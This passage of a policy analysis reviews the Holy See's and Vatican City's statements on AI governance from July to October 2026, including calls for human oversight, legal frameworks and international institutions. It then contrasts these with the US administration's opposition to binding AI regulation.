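Participants in a discussion held by Tanner and colleagues noticed that the panel has a mandate for three years, but the Dialogue has one for only one more meeting. Unless governments extend the Dialogue's mandate, the panel could deliver its last report with no Dialogue to discuss it. The Geneva meeting encouraged some participants, especially because governments of the global South had a real chance to shape it. Others found the talks abstract and the way forward unclear.

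### What the Holy See asked for from July to October

The Holy See, and once Vatican City, spoke about AI at least nine more times in the four months after the report came out. Most of the speakers asked for more than Formica did in June.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker and audience | What the speaker wanted beyond assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, at the Global Dialogue | Human oversight and a clear chain of accountability |
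| 8 July | Pope Leo, in a message to the AI for Good summit | Nothing specific, only dialogue |
| 9 July | Sister Raffaella Petrini, to ministers at the WSIS Forum | Legal frameworks, independent oversight and perhaps slower adoption |
| 13 July | The Holy See's delegation in New York, in a debate on development | Nothing specific |
| 21 August | Pope Leo, to Catholic legislators | Laws and independent oversight |
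| 23 September | Cardinal Pietro Parolin, at a UN meeting on AI and development | Limits, and governance by the international community |
| 29 September | Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, at a UN meeting on nuclear weapons | Two existing treaties on nuclear arms |
| 2 October | Balestrero, at an event on the encyclical | Unspecified action |
| 30 October | Pope Leo, to AI scientists | Institutions, especially international ones |

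Balestrero, who represents the Holy See at the UN in Geneva, called there for "robust governance", but added that he did not want limits on AI "as obstacles for their own sake". This leaves room for limits that protect people.

Balestrero also said that every critical choice made by an automated system "must be subject to human oversight", as Catholic Culture quotes him. According to *Holy See*, a Vatican News report (de Carvalho, 2026), his reason was that only persons can bear full moral responsibility. He therefore wanted responsibility to be traceable from the developer to whoever deploys the system. He didn't define "critical" or say how much oversight is enough. A bank employee who has ten seconds to approve each loan decision, for example, isn't really checking it.

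He told governments that such a profound change needs a political response of the same magnitude. He also complained of an obvious lack of institutions able to deal with the challenges, but did not propose one.

The Pope's message the next day was much milder. Leo XIV (2026), in *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, assured the ITU's yearly AI for Good summit of the Holy See's "openness to dialogue". Parolin, the Pope's secretary of state, had signed the message, and Balestrero read it out. It introduced a video about the encyclical, so a list of demands would have been out of place.

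Petrini's speech on 9 July went furthest of the July statements. She heads the government of Vatican City, an ITU member in its own right, and she spoke for that state, not for the Holy See. She was addressing a round table of ministers at the WSIS Forum, a yearly UN meeting on digital development. The text is in Vatican City State's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Is Never Purely a Technical Matter* (2026). She asked for "solid legal frameworks" to guarantee independent oversight, norms that identify who must answer for a decision, and regulation of data ownership. She then said that "prudence and rigorous evaluation may require a slower pace when adopting AI".

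That sentence closely follows paragraph 106 of the encyclical, including the clause about a slower pace that Formica's text had left out. With that clause, an assessment can mean that someone has to wait for the result. But Petrini said "may", and she was talking about adoption. She did not ask companies to pause development. A hospital could put off buying a system until someone had evaluated it, while the developer went on training the next one.

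On 13 July the Holy See Mission to the UN (2026) spoke about AI more generally. It accepted that AI could speed up progress on the UN's development goals, but said that no change that undermines human dignity counts as an improvement, however efficient or profitable. This sets a standard for judging policies without requesting a specific one.

Leo's address to Catholic legislators was more likely to lead to rules because his listeners can propose and vote on laws. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (Leo XIV, 2026), he told them that their task is "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He wanted legislation to protect users from exploitation, preserve privacy, make the use of new technologies transparent and ensure that these technologies strengthen democratic institutions. He also quoted the call for "robust legal frameworks" and independent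 oversight from the same paragraph 106 of the encyclical.

The Holy See's case for assessment, its call for laws and its acceptance of a slower pace had all appeared in one paragraph that Leo published in May, so its position had not hardened over the summer. Formica used the part that almost every government could support, and Petrini and Leo used the rest with audiences that had more power to act on it.

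Leo told the legislators that oversight can work at local, national and international levels. This reflects subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that a higher authority should not take over what a lower one can do well. A legislator could follow his advice by passing a national law without supporting a UN regulator. Leo did not mention a treaty in the address, although Francis had asked for a binding one in his peace message for 2024.

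On 23 September, Parolin told a UN meeting that technologies are advancing unpredictably, which makes their long-term effects on human dignity and the common good hard to assess. Formica had concluded from the same passage of the encyclical that governments need scientific assessments. Parolin concluded that it is necessary "to embrace the concept of limits", even though limits may at first seem contrary to progress. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin addresses UN meetings on AI, Declaration on Right to Development* quotes the passage.

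The argument from uncertainty to limits also assumes that some mistakes would be hard to undo. Otherwise, a government could let people use a new technology and correct any problems later. Parolin didn't say what he wanted to limit. He had just said that machines may relieve people of burdensome tasks but not at the expense of their "irreplaceable role", so he may have meant the replacement of people more than the power of AI models. He did say that the international community has a duty to "govern and orient" the change.

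El-Kassis turned to AI in nuclear weapon systems, a subject outside the panel's mandate. He warned that it shortens the time for decisions and adds new sources of error, which could make escalation more likely. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat rues AI integration into nuclear weapons amid rising rhetoric* reported this on 2 October, three days after he spoke. El-Kassis also repeated the Holy See's support for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons and for bringing the 1996 test-ban treaty into force. Neither treaty regulates AI. The Holy See has joined both, but the United States, Russia and China remain outside them.

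On 2 October Balestrero said that technology will shape the future but "should not decide what kind of future it is", according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat*. He also said that the encyclical compels the international community to take action, but the published extract doesn't specify any.

Leo's address to AI scientists on 30 October contained the clearest call for institutions. According to the Catholic World News report *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), he said that many ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the institutions to put them into practice, especially international ones, are missing. He also wanted humans to keep overseeing decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, and warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. If an AI agent were legally responsible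 for its own mistakes, for instance, the company that built it might try to avoid paying the victims.

Scientists can't create international institutions, but governments would need their help to run them. Formica had said that governance needs a sound scientific foundation, which suggests that evidence comes first. But by Leo's reasoning, if the principles are already known, governments can start building institutions while scientists are still gathering evidence, and adjust the detailed rules later.

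### The case against binding rules

Less than three weeks later, on 19 November, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Leo had asked legislators for robust legal frameworks in August, so the two men agree that AI has dangers but disagree about how strictly the law should regulate it.

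Trump's main reason is competition. Earlier in November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). When the United States voted against the panel's members in February, its officials also cited UN overreach, the risk of stifling the technology and the influence of authoritarian governments.

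The US government does intervene in AI companies' affairs, however. In June Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences. According to Tanner and colleagues, the government had also held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, which led other countries to seek reassurance by late July about their access to American models. The administration was willing to hold up a particular model but objected to standing rules, above all those that other countries would help to write. A company might prefer a clear law to a government that can intervene without one.

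The argument from competition is strong against rules that bind only one side, but much weaker against rules that bind both. If American developers had to wait six months for approval and Chinese ones did not, the United States could lose ground and the world might be no safer. If both had to wait, neither would fall behind, but it would be hard to check that the other side was complying. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but nothing comparable reveals what a developer is training inside a data centre. Participants in the July discussion said that distrust between the United States and China was already limiting cooperation.

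China and its partners in the Group of Friends are more welcoming to the UN, but they might also resist binding rules. They insist that each country may choose its own path, which would let any of them refuse a rule that didn't suit its national conditions. Smaller countries are keeping their options open. El Salvador co-chaired the UN meeting with Estonia and also joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. In June, it and 33 other countries signed a US-backed statement that favours growth.

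Another speaker in Geneva, who works with AI companies, objected that rules may be out of date by the time governments finish writing them. She wanted rules to reflect the risks of each industry. Outdated rules are a serious problem for a law that sets a technical threshold, such as an amount of computing power, because developers may soon match today's best models with much less. The Holy See's requests would go out of date more slowly, since the principle that some person must answer for every decision doesn't depend on how a model works. A court would still need to know which person is responsible for which decisions.
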